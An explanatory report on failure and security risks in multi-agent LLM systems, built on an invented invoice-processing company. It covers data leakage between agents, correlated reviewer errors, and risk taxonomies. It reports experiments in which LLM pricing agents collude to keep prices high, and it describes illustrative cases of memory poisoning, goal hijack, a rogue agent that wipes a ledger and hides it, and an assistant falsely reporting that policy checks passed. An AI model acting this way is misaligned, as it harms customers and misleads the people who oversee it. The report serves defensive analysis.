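With six agents running on Llama 3.1 70B, the questioner recovered an average of 25.3% of the details when every agent could talk to every other, and 13.0% when they formed a chain. When the document was at one end of the chain, the recovery rate fell from 21.8% for the next agent to 13.5%, 6.4%, 3.5% and 1.3% for those further along. Most of the leakage happened in the first two or three rounds, so limiting the number of rounds would probably help only if the limit were very low.

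GPT-4o leaked only about 1% to 5% in all the networks, and the order of the networks by leakage was less consistent. A company that uses a model that leaks less may gain little from rearranging its agents. A shared memory can also cancel the benefit of distance between agents, because it directly links all the agents that use it.

### Differential privacy

Raza and colleagues recommend several mathematical and hardware techniques for protecting data. One is differential privacy, the use of random noise to limit one person's influence on a result. Formally, a randomised procedure $M$ satisfies it if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ only in one person's record, and any set $S$ of possible results,

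$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

The privacy budget is $\varepsilon$, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for exceptions. If $\delta$ is zero and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, changing one person's record can make any result at most about 1.11 times as likely. If $\varepsilon$ is 8, the factor is almost 3,000, a much weaker guarantee.

When a developer trains a model with the method, $D$ contains the training records and the result is the finished model. The guarantee makes it hard to extract any one person's record from the model. But it doesn't cover Moreau's invoice, which arrives after training. The model has her account number in its prompt and can copy it into a message like any other text.

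Raza and colleagues suggest also adding noise when agents exchange information. That could work for the average fee paid to freelancers, but not for an account number. Suppose a message had to satisfy the formula with $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0$, and be equally reliable for each of the 100 million possible eight-digit numbers. Every wrong number would have to be at least $1/e$, or 37%, as likely to appear as the right one. The chance of the message containing the right number would then be at most about 1 in 37 million, so Moreau would almost certainly not be paid.

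### Computing on data without revealing it

The other techniques let computers use data while hiding it from someone.

| Technique | What it protects | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Secure multi-party computation | Each organisation's data from the others in a joint calculation | Many extra messages, and a calculation that everyone has to agree on in advance |
| Homomorphic encryption | Data from whoever runs the computer, which calculates without decrypting it | Calculations that are often thousands of times slower |
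| Secure enclave | Data in use from other software and the machine's owner, through an isolated part of the processor | A smaller slowdown, but reliance on the chip maker, whose designs have had security flaws |

Suppose three companies want to know their total losses to invoice fraud without any of them revealing its own. Each splits its figure into three random numbers that add up to it, keeps one, and sends one to each of the others. Each then adds up the three numbers it holds and publishes the sum. The three published sums add up to the total loss, but no single company has seen another's figure.

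None of these techniques determines whether a disclosure is appropriate. If only two companies took part in the calculation, each could subtract its own loss from the total to learn the other's, even if the calculation worked correctly. An enclave could hide the enquiries agent's work from the computer's owner while the agent e-mailed Moreau's account number to another photographer.

### Sharing and keeping less

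The most direct protection is to keep the account number out of all six of the agents' messages. The intake agent could pass on "supplier 417", and the payment software could look up the account when it sends the money.

References and partial records can still reveal private information when combined. If one agent can match supplier numbers to names and another can match the same numbers to payments, someone who questions both can work out what Moreau earns. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) calls this compositional privacy leakage and tests it by splitting information between agents so that no single agent has enough to reveal the private fact.

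When agents need to exchange text, software can redact it on the way. El Yagoubi and colleagues tested a program that removed unneeded details from messages and memory in 120 tasks. Leakage inside the system fell from 31.5% to 2.4%. Task success also fell, from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly because some agents legitimately needed what the program removed. In a system that processes 500 invoices a day, a similar loss would leave about 24 more for a person to finish. When the researchers blocked all sharing of sensitive data between agents in another 50 tasks, success dropped to between 35% and 65%.

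The result for redaction is probably optimistic, because the program had a list of the sensitive details and knew which ones each task needed. A company would have to write such lists itself. Easier measures did little to reduce leakage inside the system. Asking the agents to protect privacy lowered it only from 31% to 29%, and filtering the final answer did not change it. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) also points out that filters and access controls offer no formal guarantee against leakage that builds up along a series of agents.

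Separate memories can stop the enquiries agent from finding what the payments agent stored, but only if the database enforces the separation. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), the system should have denied 164 searches, but 43.9% of them leaked information. Searches also missed permitted information in 14.3% of 28 attempts.

Someone also has to decide which memory each fact belongs in. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) bases its privacy labels on individual survey answers, so the same kind of fact can be private for one person and not for another. If one freelancer is happy for the company to mention that they worked on its catalogue, but Moreau does not want a rival client to know about such work, a single rule for that kind of fact would be wrong for one of them.

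Expiry, which Raza and colleagues also recommend, limits what can leak in later tasks. The invoice system could delete Moreau's entry when the bank confirms her payment, since the accounts system keeps the permanent record. El Yagoubi and colleagues didn't test expiry, so their results don't show how much it lowers task success. Deleting the entry would probably also remove the information that Moreau always bills half her fee in advance, so the records agent would query her next invoice.

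### Duties under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its close UK equivalent protect information about identifiable people. They cover Moreau's personal account number, but usually not the account number of a limited company such as Calder Print. They also cover ordinary facts about people, such as the preferences that agents often leaked in tests by Guo and colleagues.

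Purpose limitation requires an organisation to collect personal data for specified purposes and not to use it in ways incompatible with them. Moreau gave her account number so that the company could pay her, so an agent shouldn't later use it as an example for another photographer. Data protection by design and by default requires the company to build in safeguards from the start and, by default, to process only the data necessary for each purpose. El Yagoubi and colleagues argue that, on a strict reading, unnecessary sharing between a company's own agents may already break these rules. They add that regulators and legal scholars have yet to settle how the law treats messages between such agents.

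People can also ask an organisation to erase their data, for example when it no longer needs the data for the original purpose. The organisation normally has a month to respond, and can keep data the law requires it to keep, such as an invoice needed for tax. If it erases the data, it must tell anyone it has passed the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

Suppose Moreau stops working for the company and asks it to erase everything it can. The invoice stays in the accounts system. But her e-mail had also asked for early payment because she was behind on her rent, and an agent had turned this into a memory that "the catalogue photographer has money trouble". A second agent then used that memory in a summary of suppliers who might accept lower fees, and neither the memory nor the summary contains her name.

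A search for "Moreau" would find neither of them. Similarly, El Yagoubi and colleagues found only 18% of leaks by searching for exact text and standard formats. As with the false bank account, software can instead use the sources recorded with each entry to find everything the agents derived from her e-mail. The company can then delete those entries, along with their copies in the vector database, and rewrite the summary without her. It also needs a way to avoid restoring the entries from old backups. If it has used the entries to train a model, it may have to retrain the model, which costs far more.

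Deleting the entries isn't enough if the agents can still work out what was in them. *GateMem* (2026), a benchmark for shared memory, sets a stricter test, in which an agent must not later recover, confirm or indirectly reconstruct the forgotten detail. The company could check this by asking the enquiries agent whether the catalogue photographer had money trouble. The agent would fail if it replied that it couldn't discuss her finances because she had asked the company to forget her rent arrears.

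## Failures that need no attacker

The invoice system can lose money even if nobody attacks it and no private data leaks. Agents that depend on each other can fail in four ways, which people often confuse:

- Cascading error: one agent makes a mistake and others build on it. The intake agent misreads £1,240 as £12,400, and the payments agent pays £12,400.
- Miscoordination: agents with compatible aims take actions that don't fit together. The company runs two payments agents to clear a backlog, both see that the same invoice is unpaid, and both pay it.
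- Shared error: several agents settle on the same wrong answer, because they work alike or because they defer to each other. Three reviewer agents running on one model all read a smudged 1 as a 7.
- Collusion: agents coordinate to their owners' benefit and at someone else's cost. Calder Print and two rival printers use agents to quote for catalogue work, and all three agents keep their prices high.

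Raza and colleagues list "collusive failure" among the risks of multi-agent systems, but they use "collusion" for agents that confirm one another's errors. In economics, colluding firms gain at their customers' expense. When three reviewer agents confirm a wrong amount, the company that owns them bears the loss, and nobody gains except perhaps a supplier.

The two problems need different remedies. The company can deal with the reviewers by giving one of them the original purchase order. That would not help with the printers, whose agents are doing what their owners want. The company agreed to the high price when it placed each order, so every invoice matches. Someone has to check whether the prices are too high, perhaps by getting a quote from a printer that sets its prices by hand.

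### A testable meaning of "emergent"

Emergent behaviour can be defined narrowly as a property of the group that tests of single agents do not predict, though people often use the term for any group behaviour that surprises them. To apply the narrow definition, the company tests each agent alone, writes down what the results imply for the whole system, and then runs the system to check the prediction.

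In the earlier example of three agents in a row, the company would expect from tests of each agent that the full system would be wrong about 14% of the time. If the system is wrong that often, the company has a serious problem but not an emergent one. If it is wrong 30% of the time, the agents' interaction is probably adding errors, and improving each agent separately may not help.

For example, each of the two payments agents passes its own test because it pays an unpaid invoice exactly once, but together they pay the same invoice twice.

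Under this definition, a failure can stop being emergent when someone devises a better test. For example, the company can find the double payment before release if it tests one payments agent while another program pays the same invoice.

### When an error spreads

*From Spark to Fire* (2026) models an error passing between agents much as epidemiologists model an infection. In the early stages, the model is approximately

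$$\mathbf{s}(t+1) \approx \bigl((1-\delta)I + \beta A\bigr)\,\mathbf{s}(t)$$

The list $\mathbf{s}(t)$ contains each agent's chance of holding the error after round $t$. The matrix $A$ records which agents receive which others' output, $\beta$ is how readily an error passes along a connection, $\delta$ is how readily an agent recovers from it, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The error grows at first if

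$$\beta\,\rho(A) > \delta$$

where $\rho(A)$, the largest eigenvalue of $A$, rises as agents become more connected. For four agents that all exchange messages, it is 3. If three of them exchange messages only with the fourth, it is about 1.7. Suppose $\delta$ is 0.2. An error then grows among the four peers if $\beta$ is above about 0.07, and around the central agent if $\beta$ is above about 0.12. In a one-way chain $\rho(A)$ is zero, because an error can travel to the end but can't return to reinforce itself.

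In the experiments, errors spread rapidly through a central agent and built up more slowly among peers, probably because the other agents accepted the central agent's output more readily. Based on the connections alone, errors should have spread more easily among peers.

Kim and colleagues found that a central agent can also stop errors from spreading. Their orchestrators compared the other agents' results before combining them. When an orchestrator or peers checked the work, the factual error rate was on average 22.7% lower than for a single agent. When separate agents worked without such checks, it was 4.6% higher. An orchestrator can therefore limit a cascade if it checks results, but may spread it if it only forwards them.

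Kim and colleagues measured how coordination failures compound and found a value of 17.2 for separate agents. This measure had no statistically significant effect of its own on performance once they accounted for other features of coordination, such as efficiency.

### Work that doesn't fit together

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studied seven multi-agent frameworks, which failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks. Human experts listed 14 types of failure, and a language model then used the list to label 1,642 execution records.

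A little over 40% of the failures were problems of system design, such as agents disobeying the task specification or repeating steps. About a third were misalignment between agents, for example when one ignored another's input or failed to ask for clarification. The rest were failures to check the work properly. A single agent can also repeat a step or skip a check, so many failures of multi-agent systems don't come from having several agents. The failure rates were measured on particular tasks with models from 2025 or earlier, so they may not hold today.

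More channels between agents can cause more miscoordination. Kim and colleagues counted cases where agents misread messages, took conflicting tasks or worked from different versions of the facts. The rate was 1.8% with an orchestrator, 3.2% with messages between peers, and 12.4% with both. It was zero for agents that never communicated, since they had nothing to coordinate.

In most such experiments, one owner controls all the agents. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) considers a setting closer to trade between companies, where agents act for different people and hold private information. Some failures in this setting, such as never discovering what another agent can do, are not in the list by Cemri and colleagues. Others, such as failing to ask for clarification, become more acute. For instance, Calder Print's agent might have the information that half an order is late,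 while the invoice company's agent has no indication that it should ask.

### What a second opinion is worth

Suppose the company adds three reviewer agents and follows the majority's verdict on whether an invoice is correct. Each reviewer is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are right is

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 89.6\%$$

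If the reviewers always make the same errors, the majority is right only 80% of the time, and the company is paying for two reviewers that don't improve accuracy.

Reviewers that share a model probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Running the model again helps with random errors, since it may read an amount correctly on the second attempt, but does little about a scan that it misreads every time. Giving the reviewers different job titles in their prompts doesn't change the model that reads the scan.

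Different models can share errors too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to judge how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. A standard formula gives the number of independent votes that $k$ judges are worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

Here $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. In the main test it was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be worth only about 2.6.

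The panel was right 72.0% of the time, while a panel of independent judges of the same quality would have been right about 94% of the time. The best single judge scored 71.8%, and on two other sets of questions the best single judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap.

The table applies Kohli's correlation to the three invoice reviewers, on the assumption that they act as a single reviewer on 39.1% of invoices and judge the rest independently.

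| Reviewers' errors | Majority is right | Verdict is right when all three agree |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 89.6% | 98.5% |
| Correlated, as in Kohli's main test | 85.8% | 88.3% |
| Identical | 80.0% | 80.0% |

The last column matters most to the clerk. A unanimous verdict would be wrong about once in 65 invoices if the reviewers were independent, but once in five if they were identical. The correlation for invoices could be lower than Kohli's, because an invoice has one correct amount. People disagreed to a moderate or high degree on two-thirds of Kohli's questions, so some of the models' shared "errors" may have been reasonable answers.

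Models from different developers can make the same mistakes, so the company can't judge whether two models are independent by who built them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to have more strongly correlated errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the two models have no publicly stated connection. A better test is to run two models on old invoices with known faults and count how often both miss the same fault.

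Agents can also lose their independence when they discuss their answers. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting case in which agents criticised each other's answers and a correct minority view disappeared. In another, agents working towards a consensus settled near the midpoint. These individual cases don't show how often this happens, but it is sensible to record each reviewer's verdict before it sees the others'.

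### Agents that keep prices high

Economists look for collusion by comparing prices with two benchmarks: the competitive price, at which no firm could earn more by changing only its own price, and the monopoly price, which a single owner of all the firms would charge. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) uses "autonomous algorithmic collusion" to mean that algorithms reach prices above the competitive level without anyone designing them to collude.

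In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for rival firms in a simulated market. They instructed each agent to maximise long-run profit. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales, and wrote notes for its next turn. The agents couldn't exchange messages, and their instructions didn't mention collusion.

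Across 42 runs of 300 rounds, prices generally ended above the competitive level of 1.47. The monopoly price was 1.92. In half the runs, the instructions mentioned that pricing below the competitor typically sells more, and the average price was 1.69. In the other half, the instructions repeated the importance of profit, and prices were higher, sometimes above the monopoly level.

To find out why, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier rounds and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent's next price rose by 0.039 on average, about 5% of the monopoly markup. Concern about price wars therefore seems part of the explanation, although replacing the notes also removed whatever else the agent had written.

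Newer models can behave the same way. Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, using the instructions that stressed profit. The average price was 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Profits rose less, to about 43% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

Real competitors may use different models. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested this with inexpensive models from four developers, in markets of four firms. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. Each row of the table covers 20 runs of 200 rounds, and the profit column shows the share of the possible gain from collusion that the firms captured.

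| Firms' models | Gain captured | Average price | Runs with stable prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 |

The GPT agents' prices usually drifted so far above the monopoly level that the firms lost customers, which hurt them as well as the buyers. This is closer to miscoordination than collusion. Four of the all-Gemini runs look more like a shared error. In those runs, every agent stayed at its opening price of 3.00 and earned less than half the competitive profit, while the agents' notes described a stable cooperative equilibrium.

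The GPT agents' drift is also emergent in the narrow sense, at least by the simple test of whether opening prices predict it. GPT had the lowest average opening price of the four models, at 1.87, yet the all-GPT markets ended with the highest prices. Asking a model about its intentions isn't a reliable test either. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a seller to collude, it said it would not.

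Mixing models didn't reliably prevent collusion. Firms captured an average of 31% of the possible gain across all the mixed markets, compared with 40% in the single-model markets, but the difference was not statistically significant. The market with one of each model looked much more competitive, but that result was not significant after correcting for the seven mixtures tested.

Telling agents not to collude may not be enough. Lee describes a 2026 experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which an instruction forbidding collusion had little effect, while enforcement from outside the agents reduced it. Preventing agents from exchanging messages may help, but it isn't sufficient either, since the agents in both pricing experiments couldn't exchange any. Fish and colleagues cite an experiment by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, in which models used their ability to communicate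 to collude.

Agents can also divide a market between them, as *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found in another simulation. One printer's agent might stop quoting for catalogues while another's stops quoting for leaflets. The invoice company would then receive fewer quotes, but it wouldn't see the matching prices that might make it suspicious.

All of these markets were simulations, simpler than real ones. The best evidence from a real market comes from petrol stations in Germany. According to Lee, earlier research found that profit margins rose after two local rivals both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. That evidence is about pricing software in general, so it doesn't show that language models raise prices in practice.

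Competition law generally requires an agreement between firms, which is hard to find when two agents have only watched each other's prices. That difficulty may not protect companies, however. Daniel Glad of the US Department of Justice, quoted by Fish and colleagues, warned in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

### Remedies and their limits

An outside check compares the agents' work with evidence they didn't produce. Cemri and colleagues found that adding a verification step to one system raised task success by 15.6%. In the invoice system, the payment software can compare each amount with the order in the accounts system. It can also lock an invoice while one agent is paying it, which prevents the double payment. But if the order is wrong, the software will approve a wrong payment. The company can't check the printers' quotes this way because it has no record of what the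 competitive price would have been.

Using different models helps less than it might seem. In Kohli's tests, going from five judges to nine added the equivalent of only 0.22 votes. Kim and colleagues mixed stronger and weaker models on a web research task. Under an orchestrator, mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower than teams of only the stronger model. Mixed teams of peers scored 2 points higher, mostly because of the stronger model. Giving the reviewers different evidence may work better than giving them different models. One could see the e-mail, another the purchase order, and another the warehouse's delivery record.

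Using fewer agents removes handovers where errors can enter. It also saves work, because Kim and colleagues estimate that the number of model turns grows faster than the number of agents:

$$T = 2.72\,(n+0.5)^{1.724}$$

By this formula, going from three agents to six raises the number of turns from about 24 to 69. The formula is a rough guide, since different arrangements of three agents averaged from 11 to 44 turns. Across the study's six benchmarks, multi-agent systems did 0.3% worse than single agents on average, so a single agent would do about as well on many tasks.

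However, merging agents can weaken security. If the company combined the intake and payments agents, one agent would both read strangers' e-mails and move money. Replacing an agent with ordinary software is a safer way to simplify the system. For example, matching an invoice number to an order rarely needs a language model.

Limits on repeated delegation stop agents from passing work around indefinitely. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a catalogue of 63 incidents in deployed systems, including runaway loops and endless retries. In the invoice system, the records agent might return an unmatched invoice to the intake agent, which reads the same scan and sends back the same wrong number. After two returns, the orchestrator's software should pass the invoice to a person.

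The company also needs to limit how many subagents a task can create. If every agent may create three subagents, two levels of delegation can produce 12 subagents, and four levels can produce $3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120$. Limiting only the number of levels would still let one agent create 50 subagents directly, so the company should also limit the total for the whole task. Any limit will interrupt some difficult but legitimate work, which a person will have to finish.

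A circuit breaker is software that automatically halts a type of action when a measurement passes a threshold. The payment software could stop all transfers if the total for an hour exceeded £100,000, or if the share of invoices that fail to match an order suddenly tripled. Like the stop control, the breaker has to run outside the agents, and a person has to reset it. Too low a threshold would stop payments at the end of every busy month, but raising it would let a cascade continue for longer.

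Breakers that look for sudden changes also miss slow ones. If the printers' agents raised their prices by 1% a month, no single month would look unusual, but after two years the company would be paying 27% more. Comparing each quote with the price two years earlier would reveal the increase, but someone would then have to find out how much of it was due to rising paper costs.

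## How risk taxonomies divide the field

The false bank account, the double payment and the printers' high prices all cost the invoice company money, but they have different causes and need different remedies. A risk taxonomy sorts problems like these into named classes. The company could use one to look for risks nobody has thought of, count its incidents from year to year, or decide which employee handles each problem.

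A taxonomy that did all of this well would pass five tests:

1. The classes all answer the same question, such as who caused the problem or which component failed.
2. Every problem in the field has a class, so few end up under "other".
3. Most problems have only one class. Otherwise the company counts some of them twice.
4. Two people who sort the same incident independently usually choose the same class.
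5. Knowing the class helps the company choose a control.

A "top ten" can reasonably fail the second test, since its purpose is to draw attention to the most important risks.

The fourth test is easy to misjudge. Suppose two employees sort 100 incidents into four classes and make the same choice for 70. If each of them puts 70% of the incidents under "attack" and 10% under each of the other classes, they would agree on $0.7^2 + 3 \times 0.1^2 = 52\%$ by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

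$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.70 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} \approx 0.38$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. If the employees had spread the incidents evenly over the four classes, chance agreement would be only 25%, and the same 70 matches would give a kappa of 0.60. Schemes that sort incidents by cause may score poorly on this test, because even the specialists who studied failed runs for In and colleagues seldom marked the same steps as causes.

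### Sorting by attack or harm

Raza and colleagues propose four classes of risk for multi-agent systems. Adversarial attacks are attempts to manipulate the agents, and data leakage is the disclosure of sensitive information. The third class, collusion and mode collapse, covers agents that reinforce each other's errors or settle together on a poor solution. The fourth, emergent behaviours, covers behaviour that conventional testing misses, such as agents skipping a check to save time.

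In December 2025, OWASP published a more specific list of ten risks for applications that use agents. OWASP (2025) reports that more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies contributed, and that a board with members from NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute evaluated the list. Such a review can show that experts find the list sensible, but not that two experts would assign the same incident to the same risk. The invoice examples in the table are invented.

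| Code | Risk | What it covers | Invoice example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent goal hijack | Text that turns an agent to someone else's purpose | An e-mail leads the intake agent to save a new bank account |
| ASI02 | Tool misuse | Harmful use of a tool that the agent may use | An agent deletes unpaid invoices as "old" |
| ASI03 | Identity and privilege abuse | Authority that an agent inherits or borrows | The intake agent obtains the payments agent's key |
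| ASI04 | Supply chain vulnerabilities | Outside tools, prompts or agents with hidden behaviour | The currency converter returns an instruction with its figure |
| ASI05 | Unexpected code execution | Unsafe code that an agent writes or runs | An agent runs a script from a supplier's web page |
| ASI06 | Memory and context poisoning | False content that agents later rely on | The false account stays in the shared memory |
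| ASI07 | Insecure communication between agents | Forged, altered or repeated messages | Someone resends the orchestrator's request to pay |
| ASI08 | Cascading failures | One fault or attack that spreads through linked agents | A misread amount ends up in a payment |
| ASI09 | Exploitation of human trust | People's overreliance on what agents tell them | The clerk approves a draft because of a reassuring note |
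| ASI10 | Rogue agents | Agents that depart from their purpose | An agent wipes the ledger and hides it |

The ten classes are defined by different criteria, so they often overlap. ASI04 and ASI07 are places where a problem can enter, ASI08 is a way for it to spread, and ASI09 depends on who is deceived. For example, *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by one of the list's leaders, illustrates ASI09 with a case that fits ASI06 equally well. In this case, which is much like the false bank details, a poisoned memory entry leads an assistant to report that a supplier payment has passed its policy checks, and a finance employee approves the fraudulent payment.

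Some of the names have varied too. ASI01 is "Agent Behavior Hijacking" in OWASP's press release but "Agent Goal Hijack" in the launch post from the day before. The codes have stayed the same, so a company that keeps an incident log should record those.

In the launch post for the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) insist that the risks are not theoretical. They name an incident or exploit for six of the ten. The other four (ASI03, ASI07, ASI08 and ASI09) include insecure communication and cascading failures, the two risks most specific to groups of agents. The case for including those two rests more on expert judgement than on known incidents.

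OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) is a longer list of 17 threats, T1 to T17, with recommended controls for each. It includes three that have no separate class among the ten: overloading a system's resources (T4), actions that nobody can trace (T8), and swamping human reviewers with decisions (T10). OWASP also provides questions about a reader's system to help identify the relevant threats. If an agent decides its own steps, for instance, these include manipulated goals, deceptive behaviour and untraceable actions. If it relies on stored memory, they include memory poisoning. The questions are a practical place to start because a company can answer them from what it knows about its agents' capabilities, before it knows how the agents will fail.

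The longer list has more overlap. A forged message from the orchestrator could count as poisoned communication (T12), a human attack on trust between agents (T14) or abuse of a communication protocol (T16). OWASP defines T5, cascading hallucinations, as an attack, but in one of its examples an agent mistakes a suspicious transaction for a legitimate one and other agents act on the mistake, with no attacker involved. The document still includes an explanation, probably left over from the first edition, of why OWASP saw no need to add a supply chain threat, although T17 is one.

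For general risks of language models, the document refers readers to the 2025 edition of OWASP's separate list for LLM applications. OWASP now has a 2026 edition of that list, so a company should check the cross-references before relying on them.

Even within OWASP, experts divide agent risks differently. Another OWASP project, which scores the severity of these risks, uses its own ten classes. It has separate classes for untraceable agents and for unsafe interaction with critical systems, but none for rogue agents or the exploitation of human trust.

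### Sorting by source

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners sort risks mainly by where in the system they arise:

- Privilege: an agent has more access than its task requires, or an attacker takes over its identity.
- Design and configuration: someone made a poor choice before the system started, such as checking permissions only once.
- Behaviour: an agent pursues its goal in an unexpected way, deceives people, or follows an attacker's instructions.
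- Structure: the connections between agents, tools and data allow a fault or an attack to spread.
- Accountability: nobody can establish what happened or who should answer for it.

These risk classes are convenient for dividing work. For example, the staff who manage accounts can handle privilege risks, and the engineers who design the orchestration can handle structural risks.

The risk categories overlap. To illustrate behaviour risks, the agencies describe an agent that installs security patches and can write to any file. A malicious employee from outside the IT team asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent complies by deleting the logs. It can do so because it has too much access, a privilege risk, and because nothing checks the employee's authority, a design fault.

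Accountability also fits poorly with the other risk classes, since accountability problems usually make harm harder to investigate rather than cause it. The agencies nevertheless put language models' factual mistakes in this class, under "accuracy", and put mistakes that spread between agents under structure. For detailed threat modelling, they recommend OWASP's work and MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The agencies' own classes are more useful as headings for a discussion.

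MAESTRO, from the Cloud Security Alliance, is a method for finding threats in each layer of a system's architecture. It extends STRIDE, an older method for ordinary software. OWASP encourages practitioners to consider MAESTRO but chose not to follow it, partly because it also covers threats that aren't specific to agents and partly because formal methods can deter newcomers. Working layer by layer helps reviewers examine each component thoroughly, but they also need to trace attacks that cross layers, such as the invoice fraud, which passed through an e-mail, a model, a database and the payment software.

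### Sorting by novelty, and by safety or security

Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) introduced a scheme that classifies failures in two ways. It first separates security failures, which damage the system's confidentiality, availability or integrity, from safety failures, which usually harm users or society, for example when some users get worse service than others. It also separates novel failures, which are unique to agents, from those that already exist in other AI systems but matter more in agents.

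The paper itself, by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, in *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, lists 27 failures:

| | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | 4, including an organisation's loss of knowledge | 6, including impersonation of an agent |
| Existing | 7, including hallucinations | 10, including memory poisoning |

Unlike OWASP's ten risks, the grid has explicit principles. Dividing safety from security is useful because different teams often handle them, although one failure can be both. Bryan and colleagues also separate failures from their effects, such as a wrong decision or harm to a user, so a company can record several effects for one failure. They apply this distinction imperfectly, since they list loss of knowledge as both a failure and an effect.

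Novelty is a less useful principle for classifying risks. It helps testers see where their older tests may be inadequate, but it is a poor guide to importance. Bryan and colleagues consider indirect prompt injection potentially the most significant failure for agents, and Microsoft describes memory poisoning as particularly insidious in them, yet both are listed as "existing" failures.

In June 2026, Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) announced a second version with seven more failures:

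- compromised components from outside suppliers
- hijacked goals
- compromised agents that present a false identity or inflated permissions to an orchestrator, which doesn't verify them
- visual content that misleads agents that operate a screen
- misleading material that enters early in a long session
- abuse of plugins and the Model Context Protocol
- disclosure of a system's internal details

Microsoft says it made the revision partly because open-source agents and the protocol had spread rapidly. CVE, a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, gained 99 entries in 2025 for software related to the protocol. An audit of OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework launched in January 2026, found 512 vulnerabilities.

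The new classes fill some gaps in the first version, such as the lack of a dedicated class for agents that operate a screen. However, all seven are security failures, so the safety half of the grid has no new classes. A malicious tool description could count as either a compromised component or abuse of the protocol. A class that depends on one protocol may also become outdated quickly.

The revision is based on a year of attacks by Microsoft's red team, staff who try to break the company's own systems. They exploited failures of human approval more consistently than any other weakness. This is better evidence than the predictions behind much of the first version, but in its announcement Microsoft gives no counts and says the tests contradicted some of those predictions without identifying them. Testers also look for weaknesses they know how to exploit, so their results don't measure how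 often each failure occurs in ordinary use.

Similarities between the Microsoft and OWASP schemes are not independent confirmation, because Pete Bryan led Microsoft's taxonomy and also sat on the board that reviewed OWASP's ten risks. According to Sotiropoulos and colleagues, Microsoft's failure modes also refer to OWASP's list of threats.

### Sorting by the agents' aims, or by observed failures

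None of these schemes classifies risks by what the agents are trying to achieve, as a scheme based on game theory could. Besides miscoordination and collusion, such a scheme would have a class for conflict, in which agents' aims clash and they make each other worse off, like the refund and revenue agents in IMDA's guidance. The principle is clear, but it covers only failures between agents, so there would be no class for a single agent's misreading of a scan.

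Cemri and colleagues derived their 14 failure types from records of agents doing assigned tasks. Engineers should find these types easier to recognise in a log than something as broad as "emergent behaviour". But the records don't cover systems under attack or in competition with each other, so the catalogue is little help with fraud or price-fixing.

### Three incidents under seven schemes

We can compare the schemes by how each would classify three incidents. In the first, the fraudster's e-mail puts false bank details in the shared memory, and the company pays £12,400 to the wrong account. In the second, the payments agent is slow to report back, so the orchestrator treats the task as failed and assigns it again, and the agent pays the same invoice a second time. In the third, the pricing agents of two printing companies settle on high prices without exchanging a message.

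"Nearest" marks an awkward fit.

| Scheme | False bank details | Invoice paid twice | High prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raza and colleagues | Adversarial attacks | Emergent behaviours (nearest) | Collusion and mode collapse (nearest) |
| OWASP: ten risks | ASI01, ASI06 and ASI09 | ASI08 (nearest) | ASI10 (nearest) |
| OWASP: 17 threats | T1 (memory poisoning) and T6 (goal manipulation), among others | None | T7, misaligned behaviour (nearest) |
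| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Behaviour and privilege | Structure | Behaviour (nearest) |
| Bryan and colleagues | Existing security: prompt injection, memory poisoning and bypass of human approval | None | Safety, but no listed failure |
| Agents' aims | None | Miscoordination | Collusion |
| Cemri and colleagues | Failure to check the work (nearest) | System design: a repeated step | None |

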